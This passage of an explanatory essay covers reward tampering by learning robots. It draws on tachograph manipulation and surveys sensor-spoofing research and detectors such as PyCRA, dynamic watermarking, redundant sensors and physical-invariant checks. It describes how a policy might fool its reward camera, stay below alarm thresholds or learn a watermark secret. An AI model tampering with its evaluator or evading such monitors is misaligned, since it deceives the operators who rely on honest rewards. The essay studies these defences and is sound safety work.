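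The European Commission's *Social rules in road transport* (2024) gives a narrower measure. Misuse and manipulation made up 4% of roadside offences in 2019–2020 and 6% in 2021–2022. Combined with the totals in the companion *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024), these shares give roughly 1.3 such offences per hundred vehicles checked in the first period and 2.6 in the second. More drivers may have cheated, or officers may have become better at choosing whom to stop. Enforcement was also changing, as the number of officers trained to analyse digital tachographs fell by about 15% between the two periods. National practice varies widely, and in the Netherlands manipulation and misuse accounted for 35% of roadside offences.

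These figures can't show whether the smart tachograph works, because only 2% of the vehicles checked in 2021–2022 had one. They are also hard to compare with the figures from 2007 and 2008, which cover all recording-equipment offences. According to a European Parliament summary, the Commission reported a rise in detected manipulation before June 2019 and used it to argue for the new device. The published statistics therefore show no sign that the 2012 magnet rules reduced manipulation, though it might have risen further without them.

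Tachographs have changed a great deal since then. The European Commission's *TRACE II Tachograph Enforcement Guidance* (2023) lists the deadlines for refitting older vehicles with version 2 of the smart tachograph, the last of them in August 2025. EU Reporter describes that version as more resistant to tampering. Since 1 July 2026, vans above 2.5 tonnes that carry goods between countries have also needed a smart tachograph, and trans.info reports that German officers took three vans that lacked one off the road. Better statistics may be slow to come, because the new reporting form for member states that the European Commission (2026) adopted in April 2026 applies only from the 2027–2028 period.

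### Lessons for a robot, and where the comparison fails

The magnet problem also applies to the parcel robot. Encrypting the cable from the camera would stop somebody from substituting another video signal, but it would not stop an elbow from turning the camera towards a full bay. Protection has to begin at the sensor's physical input. A second, independent measurement helps there, and a later section explains how to combine several measurements.

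The conflict alarm needs more adjustment to suit a robot. A one-minute threshold is reasonable for a driver who works a nine-hour day. The walking robot in *A Walk in the Park* received a reward every 0.05 seconds, so a minute of false readings would have given it 1,200 false rewards. An alarm that only records an entry for an inspector could also come too late, because the learning algorithm might already have trained on those rewards. Unlike the transport authorities, the robot's operator can hold back doubtful episodes from training until someone has checked them.

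The tachograph's history also shows that the people who service an instrument can tamper with it. The technician who calibrates the warehouse camera has the same opportunity as the tachograph workshop, even if the camera is moved to the ceiling.

The comparison fails on deterrence. Transport Online's *Illegale tachograaf en zestien ritten zonder chauffeurskaart kosten chauffeur 14.500 euro* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Danish police fined a driver 108,000 kroner, about €14,500, over an illegal tachograph and sixteen trips without his driver card. In the same month, the Spanish Guardia Civil arrested two lorry drivers on suspicion of falsifying records, according to The Leader's *Two drivers arrested over tampered tachograph on AP-7 near Cartagena* (2026). The law requires member states to check only 3% of the days that drivers work, but drivers who fear penalties like these may follow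 the rules on unchecked days too.

A robot learns only from the rewards it gets. If auditors catch 3% of its false successes and change those rewards from 1 to 0, tampering still earns 0.97 on average, while an honest policy that succeeds nine times in ten earns 0.9. To deter tampering the way a fine would, the designer would have to build a large penalty into the reward.

However, the robot is easier to check, because an operator can inspect every episode in a warehouse, but no police force could monitor all the driving of six million vehicles.

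### Sharing a camera with the evaluator

A camera out of the robot's reach is usually one that the robot doesn't need for its own work, and this has a cost. Everitt and colleagues distinguish the agent's observation, O^A, from the observation that goes to the reward function, O^R. Their main model treats the two as one observation, O, which can affect reward in two ways:

O_t → R_t

O_t → A_t → R_{t+1}

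On the second path, the picture guides the agent's next action, so the agent has a reason to keep a shared camera informative. If the evaluator has a separate camera, that path runs only from O^A. The agent then loses this reason to keep the evaluator's camera informative, so its overall incentive to tamper is stronger.

In rough terms, let G be the extra reward from fooling the evaluator, C the reward lost through the time and effort it takes, and V the reward lost later because the agent can no longer see properly. Tampering with a shared camera pays when

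G > C + V

With a separate camera V drops out, and tampering pays whenever G > C.

The protection that sharing gives therefore depends on the size of V, which is probably small in many tasks. In the grid world with the fake diamonds, the agent loses little by covering the shared view, since it can reach the goal area without seeing the real tiles. A robot arm has joint sensors and often a second camera, so it could also manage for a while with one lens covered. V would be larger for a task like inserting a memory module, where the arm may need to see the slot until the end. The altered German tachograph suggests that people will also accept some loss of this kind, since somebody tampered with it even though, according to police, doing so could endanger the vehicle's assistance systems.

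Moving the evaluator's camera out of reach is a much stronger protection than V, provided that no action of the robot can change how the camera relates to the shelf. The path from action to tampering then disappears, and G no longer matters. This protection is easy to overestimate, because a camera on the ceiling is safe from the robot's elbow, but a parcel held up in the gripper may still hide the shelf or look like a parcel on it. The robot must also be unable to interfere with the camera's line of sight, its cable and the computer at the other end.

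For the warehouse, the better arrangement is probably a ceiling camera for the evaluator and a wrist camera for the policy. This gives up the modest and uncertain incentive against tampering that comes from sharing a sensor, but it rules out the accident most likely to lead to tampering, a knock to the evaluator's camera during ordinary work. Designers should avoid putting a second camera for the evaluator alone on the robot's body within the arm's reach, because the arm can knock it and the policy doesn't need it to work. Sharing one on-board sensor makes more sense outdoors, where there may be nowhere to fix a camera. A designer could also feed the ceiling camera's picture to the policy to give it some incentive to keep that view clear, but the policy would then receive the exact pictures that earn a reward.

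## Checking that a sensor is reading the real world

Even a sensor outside the robot's reach can receive a false signal, and encrypting its readings does not help, as the tachograph magnets showed. Some engineers have responded with challenge tests, in which the sensor or the machine does something unpredictable and a computer checks whether the readings change accordingly.

### Errors that enter before the reading is digital

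Yan, Shin and colleagues, in *SoK*, describe a sensor as a chain of components. (SoK stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a common label for review papers in computer security.) A transducer, such as the light-sensitive chip in a camera, turns a physical stimulus into a small electrical signal. Amplifiers strengthen the signal, filters remove unwanted parts of it, and a converter turns the result into numbers. They write each stage i as a function:

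x_{i+1} = f_i(x_i, n_i)

Here x_i is the legitimate signal entering the stage, n_i is the noise that enters with it, and x_{i+1} is the input to the next stage. An attacker's signal acts as extra noise at one or more stages. The components typically don't check their inputs, so Yan and colleagues call the arrangement a "chain of blind trust".

Suppose the true signal would give a reading of 3 and interference adds 2. The converter outputs 5, and nothing in that number shows that part of it is interference. Encryption can stop an outsider from reading or replacing the 5 on its way to the computer, and a digital signature can show which device produced it. Neither can recover the 3, because the signal and the interference combined before the converter produced a number. Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication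 for Active Sensors* that defences against such attacks must also work at the physical level.

Sensors are open to interference because they respond to more than they were built to measure. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides these unintended responses into two groups. In the first, the signal is of the right kind but too strong or outside the intended frequencies, as when a bright light saturates a camera. In the second, the signal is of the wrong kind. Sound can shake the tiny moving parts of a motion sensor, for example, and a laser can make some microphones register speech. Manufacturers mostly test how accurately a sensor measures its intended signal, and datasheets leave out these other responses, so a robot's designer can't look them up there.

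Yan and colleagues treat changes to the thing being measured as a separate problem. If somebody points a hairdryer at a thermometer, the reading is still correct for the air around it. A photograph in front of a working camera is a similar case, which a later section covers along with seals.

### The spoofing record by type of sensor

In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers from 2015 to 2025 on attacking and defending the sensors of self-driving cars, ground robots and drones. They traced each attack from the sensor through the vehicle's software to see whether it could plausibly cause a crash or a wrong turn. Xiao and colleagues compared attacks by range, cost, equipment size and the knowledge an attacker needs.

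**Satellite positioning.** Researchers have transmitted forged satellite signals that gradually overpowered the genuine ones, so that a vehicle's estimated position drifted without an obvious jump. In some tests the error was large enough to take a vehicle off the road. The forgery has to match the real signals closely, and attackers can often control the resulting position only to within metres. Most modern vehicles combine satellite data with other sensors, which reduces the effect, but Xiao and colleagues describe an attack on one such system that worked when the other sensors' readings were uncertain and the estimate relied mostly on the satellite position. Published defences include comparing readings from several receivers and checking the position against inertial sensors.

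**Inertial sensors** measure acceleration and rotation, and many contain microscopic parts that vibrate strongly at particular frequencies. Sound near those frequencies has produced false motion readings, in one case from 7.7 metres away. The attacker needs to know how the particular sensor responds, and background noise, mounting and shielding all affect the result. A drone's control loop can ignore many of the rapid oscillations that such an attack causes. But a stabiliser that acts on a false reading will correct for a movement that never happened, and may shake the device as a result. Errors in measured rotation speed also add up over time to a wrong heading. Proposed defences include acoustic isolation, software that removes the disturbance, and using several sensors with different resonant frequencies.

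**Ultrasonic range finders** measure distance by timing the echo of a sound pulse. Xiao and colleagues cite an attack that jammed them with other ultrasound. Jamming makes a sensor useless but doesn't let the attacker control the distance it reports.

Attackers have used lasers to add false points to a lidar's picture, creating vehicles that were not there, and have also made real obstacles disappear. These attacks worked only over limited angles and with a limited number of points. Faking a convincing object within five metres of a modern lidar is still difficult because an object that close should return dense, detailed points. Newer lidars make spoofing harder by varying the timing of their pulses or giving each pulse a recognisable pattern, though researchers have since attacked some of these models too.

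**Cameras.** Experimenters have blinded cameras with lasers from more than ten metres away using inexpensive equipment, although it is hard to keep a beam on a distant lens. Others have created false objects with projected images or infrared light, or blurred the picture by disturbing the camera's stabiliser with sound. Results depend on the lighting, the distance and how much the camera moves. Defenders can check whether objects persist from one frame to the next and fit the rest of the scene. The section on the learned evaluator covers stickers and patterns that fool the image classifier.

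Zhang and colleagues found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against a system that combines several sensors. Benchmarks suggest that combining sensors makes single-sensor attacks harder, but some attackers who planned for this still succeeded. Both reviews rely largely on judgement to compare defences, because the original experiments used different equipment and conditions.

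Some limits that protect a car would not protect a reward. A false obstacle usually has to persist for several frames before a car brakes, and Zhang and colleagues cite work in which sustaining an error for six frames was much harder than causing it once. But in *WoVR+*, one misjudged frame is enough to affect the reward. A false obstacle must also appear close to the car's path to matter, while a false parcel only has to appear where the evaluator expects one.

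An ordinary robot lacks most of the equipment used in these experiments, such as lasers and radio transmitters, but its own movements can still disturb its sensors. Xiao and colleagues learned from system developers that vibration sensors at certain positions on a circuit board read inaccurately because of resonance in the surrounding system. They also suggest studying whether an attacker could use a device's own motors to disrupt its motion sensors. The jittery early movements of Bohlinger and colleagues' walking robot suggest that a learning robot could disrupt its own motion sensors without an attacker.

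### Silencing the emitter

Passive sensors, such as cameras and microphones, measure energy already present in their surroundings, while active sensors, such as lidars and ultrasonic range finders, send out a signal and measure what comes back. PyCRA (physical challenge-response authentication), a method from Shoukry and colleagues, relies on the fact that objects with no signal of their own return an echo only while the sensor is sending.

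Let A(t) be the signal that the sensor would normally emit. PyCRA multiplies it by a switch u(t), which is either 1 or 0:

B(t) = u(t) · A(t)

At random moments, the switch goes to 0 and the emitter stops transmitting for a few milliseconds. The signal returning from the measured object should then die away, so any signal that remains must come from another source. An attacker can detect the pause and stop transmitting too, but the attacker's hardware takes time to respond, and the random timing prevents the attacker from stopping in advance.

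The sensor's own hardware is also slow to respond. In one illustration, the sensor's signal took 35 milliseconds to fade and the attacker's took only 2, so waiting for the sensor's signal to fade before checking would have missed the attack. PyCRA therefore uses a mathematical model of the sensor to predict how its signal should fade. It subtracts the prediction from the measurement, averages the square of the difference over a short window, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. A poor model requires a higher threshold, which makes attacks harder to detect.

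Shoukry and colleagues tested this on a magnetic encoder, which measures a wheel's speed from how a toothed metal ring disturbs a magnetic field. They mounted a ring from a Mazda car on an electric motor and used a second coil to inject a false signal. Over more than 30 experiments, with 10,000 measurements a second, PyCRA could reliably tell an attack from normal operation if the attacker took at least 500 to 700 microseconds to stop. At 30,000 measurements a second, the attacker had to take only 100 to 200 microseconds to be detected. The researchers surveyed commercially available coils powerful enough for such an attack and judged that all of them would take much longer than 200 microseconds to stop.

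PyCRA could also recover the true wheel speed during an attack by finding which frequencies in the signal failed to fade as predicted, but this took longer. In more than 90 experiments, the attacker's delay generally had to be 10 to 15 milliseconds for PyCRA to identify the false frequencies accurately. In a separate test on a reader for radio identification tags, PyCRA detected every eavesdropping antenna close enough to pick up the exchange, because the antenna drew energy from the signal.

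An attacker who has stopped must also decide when to start again. Starting too early, while the emitter is still silent, reveals the attack. Shoukry and colleagues make that decision harder by switching the emitter back on at reduced strength, so that the attacker needs longer to distinguish its signal from noise. Halving the strength quadruples the delay. Repeated challenges help as well. If the attacker has a probability α of restarting too early each time, the chance of catching the attack within K challenges is at least

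1 − (1 − α)^K

With α at 1%, a hundred challenges give at least a 63% chance.

These results are not a general guarantee. In *Sampling Race*, Shin, Son and colleagues (2016) found a limit in PyCRA's timing that let them bypass it on a medical drop counter.

PyCRA's design also assumes that the attacker has no direct access to the sensor and can't alter the object it measures. A robot arm may be able to reach the sensor and move the object. Suppose an ultrasonic range finder above the shelf triggers a reward when something stands within 30 centimetres. The robot could earn that reward by holding its gripper there, and it would pass the check because the gripper really is in front of the sensor, so the echo would stop and restart with the emitter. If the robot instead snagged a cable and froze the last reading, a computer running the check at the far end of the cable would detect that the reading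 did not fall when the emitter went silent.

### A secret signal in the commands

The parcel robot's camera is a passive sensor, so it has no emitter to switch off. Dynamic watermarking can work with passive sensors because it adds the unpredictable signal to the machine's commands. If a motor command includes a small random change, a genuine measurement of the machine's motion should show the effect of that change.

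These checks grew out of concern about replayed readings. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, recorded 21 seconds of sensor values before each attack and played them back in a loop while the centrifuges ran at destructive speeds. Mahesh, Tiwari and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Cybersecurity of Digital Manufacturing*, identify a similar weakness in computer-controlled machine tools, where false feedback can lead the controller to drive the machine into a faulty state. Researchers had already used random commands to expose replays when Satchidanandan and Kumar (2016), in *Dynamic Watermarking*, extended the approach to sensors that may falsify their readings in any way.

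Their simplest case is a machine with one quantity to measure and one command:

x[t+1] = a x[t] + b u[t] + w[t+1]

Here x[t] is the true value at step t, such as the speed of a wheel, and u[t] is the command to the motor. The constant a sets how much of the present value carries over to the next step, and b sets how strongly the command acts. The term w is a random disturbance with mean zero and variance σ_w². The controller receives a report z[t] instead of x[t] itself. The two are equal if the sensor has not been compromised. The controller uses the reports so far to calculate a command g_t.

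If the controller sends exactly g_t, a dishonest sensor that knows the control rule can ignore the machine altogether. It can generate its own random noise w′ with the right variance and report

z[t+1] = a z[t] + b g_t + w′[t+1]

The controller can't detect this, since w′ is just as plausible as the real disturbance. Satchidanandan and Kumar therefore have the actuator add a secret random number e[t], with mean zero and variance σ_e²:

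u[t] = g_t + e[t]

Everyone may know the variance of e, but only the actuator knows its values. Putting this command into the first equation and moving the known terms to the left gives

x[t+1] − a x[t] − b g_t = b e[t] + w[t+1]

Subtracting the secret part as well leaves only the disturbance:

x[t+1] − a x[t] − b g_t − b e[t] = w[t+1]

An honest sensor reports x, so its readings must satisfy both equations. Because e and w are independent, their variances add. The actuator can therefore apply two tests to the reports, each of which uses an average over a long run:

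Test 1: the average of (z[t+1] − a z[t] − b g_t − b e[t])² equals σ_w²

Test 2: the average of (z[t+1] − a z[t] − b g_t)² equals b²σ_e² + σ_w²

For example, let b = 1, the noise variance be 1 and the variance of the secret signal e be 0.25. Honest readings give 1.00 on the first test and 1.25 on the second. A dishonest sensor that reports made-up noise with a variance of 1.25 can pass the second test. But this noise is independent of e, so subtracting e increases the variance instead of reducing it, and the first test gives 1.25 + 0.25 = 1.50. Quieter noise could pass the first test but would then fail the second.

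| Readings | Test 1 (e subtracted) | Test 2 (e left in) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Invented to match test 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| Invented to match test 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

### Why small distortions fail too

A dishonest sensor might alter the true reading slightly. Let v be the distortion it introduces, with v = 0 for an honest sensor. The quantity in the first test is then w + v. Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that a sensor can pass both tests only if the long-run average of v² is zero.

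Passing the first test means that the average of (w + v)² equals σ_w². Since the average of w² is already σ_w², this leaves

average(v²) + 2 · average(vw) = 0

A sensor could satisfy this equation with a sizeable v that partly cancels the real disturbance. The second test closes off that possibility. Comparing it with the first shows that the average of e times v must be zero, so the distortion can't be correlated with the secret signal. The sensor can work out the sum b e + w from the true readings, but can't tell how much of it is w. Its best estimate is a fixed share of the sum,

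β = σ_w² / (b²σ_e² + σ_w²)

which is 0.8 in the example. Any distortion that tends to cancel w will therefore be correlated with e as well, and the second test forbids that. The average of vw must then be zero, and by the equation above so must the average of v². Satchidanandan and Kumar extend the result to larger systems. Under suitable conditions it holds even if every sensor is dishonest and they all cooperate.

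An average of zero over an endless run still allows an occasional false reading. In practice, the controller has to apply the tests over a limited window and accept some false alarms. A weaker secret signal needs a longer window. In the example, the invented readings give 1.50 where 1.00 is expected, and a rough calculation suggests that this gap would reach three standard errors after about 70 readings. If the variance of the secret signal were 0.01, the invented readings would give 1.02, and the same confidence would take about 45,000 readings. At 20 readings a second, the first case would take about four seconds and the second more than half an hour.

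A stronger secret signal makes detection faster but disturbs the machine more. With a simple proportional controller, the example's signal increases the variance of x by 25%. If the natural disturbance is not Gaussian (bell-shaped), Satchidanandan and Kumar's proof requires a secret signal whose effect has the same distribution as the disturbance, which doubles the variance in the tests. In their own demonstration, a simulation of an industrial process, the sensor began giving false readings at step 4,500, and the test statistic rose steadily from about that point.

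### Wind, delays and vehicle trials

The tests also need an accurate model of the machine. In *Dynamic Watermarking for General LTI Systems*, Hespanhol, Porter and colleagues (2017) show that steady wind can invalidate the tests, because its push on a vehicle comes from neither the commands nor the random noise in the model. (LTI systems are linear systems whose rules do not change over time.) The researchers add the wind to the model and adapt the tests to match. In simulations of an autonomous vehicle, the revised tests could tell a sensor attack from wind, which badly designed tests could not do.

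Delay can cause the opposite error, making a test pass when it should fail. In one of their examples, a command takes two steps to affect the measured output, but an earlier test compared the output with the secret signal from only one step before. An attacker could replace the readings entirely and still pass. Their corrected test uses the right delay, though their proof covers only one class of attacks, which includes replays.

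Hespanhol and colleagues also report an earlier trial in which watermarking detected sensor attacks in a network of autonomous vehicles under a supervisory controller. This is encouraging for machines whose motion follows a known model. A walking robot is harder to model because its feet slip and its contact with the ground keeps changing. Errors in the model could be mistaken for sensor errors.

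### When the agent issues the commands

The proof assumes that the actuator is honest and keeps e secret. This can be reasonable in a factory under attack from outside, because the operator controls the motors and wants to know what the machine is really doing. But anyone who knows e can include it in a simulation, add ordinary noise, and produce false readings that score 1.00 and 1.25.

When a robot learns from reward, its policy chooses the commands, and false readings may raise the policy's reward. The secret signal offers no protection against the policy if the policy also generates it or receives it as an input. The signal could also leak through the training record if the record stores the commands exactly as the motors received them.

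A separate controller, like the one that moves the humanoid soccer robot's legs, could add the secret random signal after the policy has chosen its action. But the policy may still receive data from joint sensors, which could clearly show the effect of the random pushes. Satchidanandan and Kumar assume in their proof that the dishonest party cannot separate the secret signal from the disturbance, so the proof does not cover a party with a second, cleaner measurement of the motion.

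An ordinary policy probably can't write false numbers into the sensor's output, however much it can infer about e. An accidental fault that increases its reward, such as a frozen reading, is more likely. Watermarking could help there because, as Satchidanandan and Kumar note, their method treats a faulty sensor and a malicious one alike. A robot that uses a language model to plan its actions is a harder case if the model can read files on the control computer, since the secret might be in one of them.

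Watermarking also works better for rewards that depend directly on the robot's motors. A walking robot's velocity does, so a random push should appear in a genuine reading. But a parcel on a shelf does not move when the arm's motors do. If the camera has turned towards the full bay, it still provides a current view of real parcels, and the arm's small random movements give the evaluator no evidence that the camera is pointing at the wrong shelf.

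## Using several sensors so that one cannot mislead

A scale under the shelf would expose the turned camera, because the camera would show a parcel while the scale registered no extra weight. The tachograph rules applied the same idea by requiring a second source of motion data. With only two instruments, though, a disagreement doesn't reveal which one is wrong. Control engineers have worked out how many sensors it takes to recover the true value when some give false readings. The number depends on how many sensors a single event can corrupt, which is hard to limit when a robot arm works among them.

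### How many sensors are enough

Engineers describe a machine by its state, the numbers that fix its present condition, such as its position and speed. A machine is observable if its sensor readings over a limited time determine that state. Lee, Shim and Eun (2018), in *On Redundant Observability*, consider an attacker who can replace the readings of a few sensors with any values. They call a machine 2q-redundant observable if it stays observable no matter which 2q sensors are removed.

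Suppose a system's state can still be worked out after removing any 2q sensors. Without noise, it is then possible to detect false readings from up to 2q sensors and to correct them from up to q. If removing some set of 2q + 1 sensors would make the state impossible to work out, the smallest undetectable attack involves 2q + 1 sensors.

For example, suppose five range finders measure the height of a lifting platform, which is really at 100 centimetres. Each one can measure the height on its own, so the system can lose any four and still measure the height. This means 2q = 4, so q = 2. In the worst case, all the false readings agree.

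| False sensors | Readings (cm) | Majority | Visible disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 100 | No |
| 2 | 100, 100, 100, 130, 130 | 100 | Yes |
| 3 | 100, 100, 130, 130, 130 | 130 | Yes |
| 4 | 100, 130, 130, 130, 130 | 130 | Yes |
| 5 | 130, 130, 130, 130, 130 | 130 | No |

If two of the five sensors give false readings, the other three outvote them. If three give the same false reading, they win the vote, but a computer can still detect a problem because the other two disagree. If all five give the same false reading, the data are identical to those from a platform that really is at 130 centimetres.

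To see why correction takes twice as much redundancy as detection, suppose two different heights could each explain the same readings, with at most q false sensors in each case. Together, the two explanations treat at most 2q sensors as false. The remaining sensors are accurate under both explanations, so their readings must fit both heights. But if the system is still observable from those sensors alone, their readings fit only one height, so the two explanations can't both hold.

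Correction and detection also conflict in use. In the row with three false sensors, a computer that assumes at most two will treat the two correct sensors as broken and output 130 with no warning. A designer who wants to catch three or four false sensors has to give up correction and reject the readings whenever any of them disagree. A drone can't reject readings for long because it needs a position estimate to stay in the air, but the operator of a reward channel can leave a doubtful episode out of training. Requiring agreement is therefore usually safer for a reward than taking a vote, although one broken sensor will then stop all learning until somebody repairs it.

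Five sensors don't always give this much protection. Lee and colleagues simulated three rotating discs joined by springs. Three sensors each measured the angle of one disc, and two measured the difference in angle between neighbouring discs. This system can correct for only one false sensor, because three false sensors can go undetected. If all three angle sensors read ten degrees too high, the difference readings don't change, and all five readings fit a machine that has turned ten degrees further. In the simulation, the researchers corrupted one angle sensor after two seconds, and their estimator kept following the true state.

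Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues (2014), in *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks*, simulated a ground vehicle with a similar gap. It had a satellite receiver to measure its position and two encoders to measure its speed. They corrupted one encoder at a time with random noise, a growing error or a replay of old readings, and their estimator identified the false encoder and still recovered the vehicle's position and speed. They did not corrupt the satellite receiver. If it had been wrong by a constant ten metres from the start, neither encoder could have revealed the error, because speed readings don't show where a vehicle started. A warehouse robot may likewise carry dozens of sensors but have only one that provides evidence of whether a parcel is on the shelf.

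### When honest sensors disagree

Real sensors never agree exactly. *Secure State Estimation* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) points out that a simple majority vote among three sensors therefore fails, because even the two uncorrupted ones give different readings.

If the noise has a known limit, the computer can allow for it. Suppose each honest range finder is wrong by at most 1 centimetre. One of Lee and colleagues' tests compares every reading with the average of all five and raises an alarm if any of them differs from it by more than √5 centimetres, or about 2.2. Noise alone can't trigger this alarm, but small false readings can pass. For the five range finders, with up to four of them false, the largest error in the average that can go unnoticed is

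(√5 + 1) × 1 cm ≈ 3.2 cm

With noise, the check can no longer guarantee that an attack is detected, but it still limits the error an undetected attack can cause. Shoukry and colleagues prove a similar result, in which an attack too small to detect can cause only a bounded error in the estimate. A bounded error is often acceptable for steering a vehicle, but whether it is acceptable for a reward depends on the formula. If the reward increases with each centimetre of height, a policy that reliably inflates the average by 3 centimetres will collect unearned reward at every step. If the reward is a fixed amount for reaching 100 centimetres, the designer can set the threshold at 103.3 and be sure that the platform has reached 100, provided at least one of the five sensors has not been compromised.

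Some noise has no firm limit, only a typical size. Mishra and colleagues handle it by averaging over time. Let p be the number of sensors and k the largest number that could be corrupt. For every possible set of p − k sensors, the computer runs a Kalman filter, a standard method that combines noisy readings with a model of how the system moves. It then calculates how far each sensor in the set departs from the filter's estimate:

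r_d(t) = y_d(t) − c_d x̂(t)

Here y_d(t) is the reading of sensor d at time t, x̂(t) is the estimated state, and c_d converts the state into the reading that sensor should give. The computer accepts a set of sensors if, for every sensor in the set, the average of r_d² over the window is at most what ordinary noise would produce plus a small margin.

An accepted set may still contain a corrupt sensor. But in the simple case of one unknown quantity and more than 2k sensors, it must also contain at least one honest sensor, and the estimate has to fit that sensor's readings. Over a long enough window, the average squared error is very likely to be no worse than that of an estimator using only the least informative set of p − k honest sensors. No method can guarantee better, because an attacker could make the k corrupt sensors output only zeros.

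The proof assumes that the attacker chooses which sensors to corrupt only once. An outsider with equipment trained on one sensor might do so, but a robot arm can block one camera, then another, then press on the scale within a single episode. The long window is also a problem because a learned evaluator like the one in *WoVR+* can issue a reward after a single frame.

### Searching for a set that agrees

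An estimator of this kind has to decide which sensors to trust while it works out the state. Shoukry and colleagues give each sensor i a marker b_i, which is 0 if the estimator trusts the sensor and 1 if it doesn't. The task is to find a state x and a set of markers that satisfy two conditions:

if b_i = 0, then ‖Y_i − O_i x‖ ≤ the noise limit of sensor i

b_1 + b_2 + … + b_p ≤ q

Y_i is a short run of readings from sensor i, adjusted for the known commands, and O_i x is the run that state x would have produced. The estimator may exclude at most q sensors, and the readings from all the others must fit the same state. An attack that falsifies only a few sensors is often called a sparse attack.

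The obvious method is to try every possible set of sensors to trust. With five range finders and at most two false, there are ten ways to choose three to trust. With 60 sensors and at most 20 false, there are about four million billion ways to choose 40. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues, 2019) notes that the problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. If half or more of the sensors are false, no search can guarantee the right answer.

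Researchers have found several ways to reduce the work. Lee and colleagues prove that the estimator can choose the size of the sets it tries, within limits. For the five range finders, it only has to test each reading as a candidate height and keep the one consistent with the most sensors. Their estimator also repeats the search only when readings from the sensors it is using stop agreeing. A faster approximation replaces the count of false sensors with a smooth quantity that is easy to minimise, but Shoukry and colleagues found that it gave wrong answers in several of their tests.

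One method pairs a logic solver with a numerical one. The logic solver proposes a set of sensors to trust, and the numerical solver checks whether their readings fit a single state of the system. If they don't, the numerical solver looks for a small group of sensors whose readings contradict each other, and the logic solver rules out every proposal that trusts that whole group. In simulations, this cut the number of attempts by a factor of 50 on average compared with ruling out one proposal at a time, and a further shortcut raised the factor to 75.

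The search takes almost no time for a robot whose reward depends on five or ten sensors, but the search time matters more in a large plant with hundreds.

### A physical model as an extra check

A designer who can't add another sensor may be able to use physics instead. Akowuah and Kong define a physical invariant as a property that always holds in a physical system because its state follows physical laws. If a vehicle is at position p_0 and moving at v_0 metres per second, its position a tenth of a second later should be close to

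p_1 = p_0 + 0.1 v_0

A satellite position far from p_1 means that the receiver, the speed reading or the model is wrong.

When the arm sets down a four-kilogram parcel, the load on its joints should fall by the parcel's weight and the load on the shelf should rise by the same amount. If the arm drops the parcel on the floor while the camera faces a full bay, the load on the joints still falls, but the reading on the scale under the shelf does not change. Comparing the two loads therefore covers the case that watermarking missed, where the camera shows a current view of the wrong place.

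Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, tested a check of this kind on eleven drones and ground rovers, some of them simulated. They started from a standard set of equations for each type of vehicle:

x′ = A x + B u

y = C x + D u

Here x is the vehicle's current state, u is the target it is steering towards, x′ is the next state, and y is the output it should show, such as its angle of tilt. The matrices A, B, C and D depend on the vehicle's weight, shape and control software. The researchers ran the vehicles through test missions and fitted the matrices to the recorded data. They call the resulting equations control invariants.

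While the vehicle runs, a small program predicts y and adds up the squared differences between its predictions and the measurements. It raises an alarm if their average passes a threshold within a fixed window of time. If the threshold is too low, a gust of wind or a sharp turn causes a false alarm, and if it is too high, the program detects attacks late or not at all. With the settings Choi and colleagues chose, the program raised no false alarms in normal operation and added less than 2.3% to the running time. The team lacked the equipment for physical attacks, so they simulated them in software by altering sensor values, motor signals and control settings.

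At the end of each window, the program clears the accumulated error and starts predicting again from the vehicle's measured state. This prevents small harmless errors from building up, but a false reading that stayed below the threshold becomes the starting point for the next prediction.

Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020), in *SAVIOR*, changed both parts of the design. Their model is nonlinear, which suits a quadcopter better because its motion depends on the angles of its body in complicated ways. In place of a window, they keep a running score for each sensor:

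S(k+1) = max(0, S(k) + |r(k)| − b)

The residual r(k) is the difference between measurement and prediction at step k, and b is an allowance for ordinary error. An alarm sounds when the score S passes a threshold τ. If b is 1 centimetre and τ is 5, a steady discrepancy of 3 centimetres adds 2 to S at every step and sets off the alarm at the third step.

In a demonstration, Quinonez and colleagues fed a drone false satellite positions, and their method raised an alarm after 0.2 seconds. On a model car, they made the lane seem half a metre from its true position, and the alarm came after 0.1 seconds. Their method detected more attacks, reacted faster and gave fewer false alarms than a version of Choi and colleagues' check that used a three-second window. They report that their method used about 5% of the processor's capacity on the drone and 2% on the car.

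These delays are short enough to be useful for a reward. At the walking robot's rate of 20 rewards a second, a delay of 0.2 seconds would let through about four false rewards. The operator could hold each reward for a second before storing it and lose very little.

### Drifts below the threshold

In the example above, a steady discrepancy of 1 centimetre never raises the score. In the simplest case, where each prediction starts from the last reading, a false height could rise by a centimetre at every step, or 20 centimetres a second, without triggering an alarm. *SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) distinguishes overt attacks, which inject a large error at once, from stealthy ones, which add a small controlled error that builds up over time.

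Quinonez and colleagues argue that no detector of this type can catch every false reading. If a model predicted a drone's motion perfectly, the drone wouldn't need sensors. Every real model has some error that the alarm has to tolerate, so a false reading within that tolerance can go undetected. Abdo, Malek and colleagues make the same point about earlier defences. Quinonez and colleagues therefore tested how far a drone could drift under false readings that never set off the alarm. Their method reduced the drift compared with the older one but didn't eliminate it.

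These experiments model an attacker who knows the threshold and plans around it. An ordinary policy does neither, but training could have a similar effect. If the operator discards every episode that sets off the alarm, the policy still gets rewarded for distortions too small to trigger it, so it may gradually settle on movements that inflate the reading by slightly less than the alarm allows. Nobody has shown this on a real robot, but the possibility is a reason to compare the final state with a fixed reference, such as the height of the shelf, since a slow drift can pass every step-by-step check and still end far from the true value.

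The model also depends on what the motors did. The policy's commands are recorded, but when a wheel slips or a motor stalls, they are a poor guide to the force applied. Showkatbakhsh and colleagues extend the redundancy condition to this case. A check that relies on both commands and readings needs redundancy in both: if up to r commands and s sensors may be false, the estimator can recover the state only if the remaining sensors would still determine it after any 2s sensors are removed and any 2r commands are treated as unknown.

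### When one event misleads every sensor

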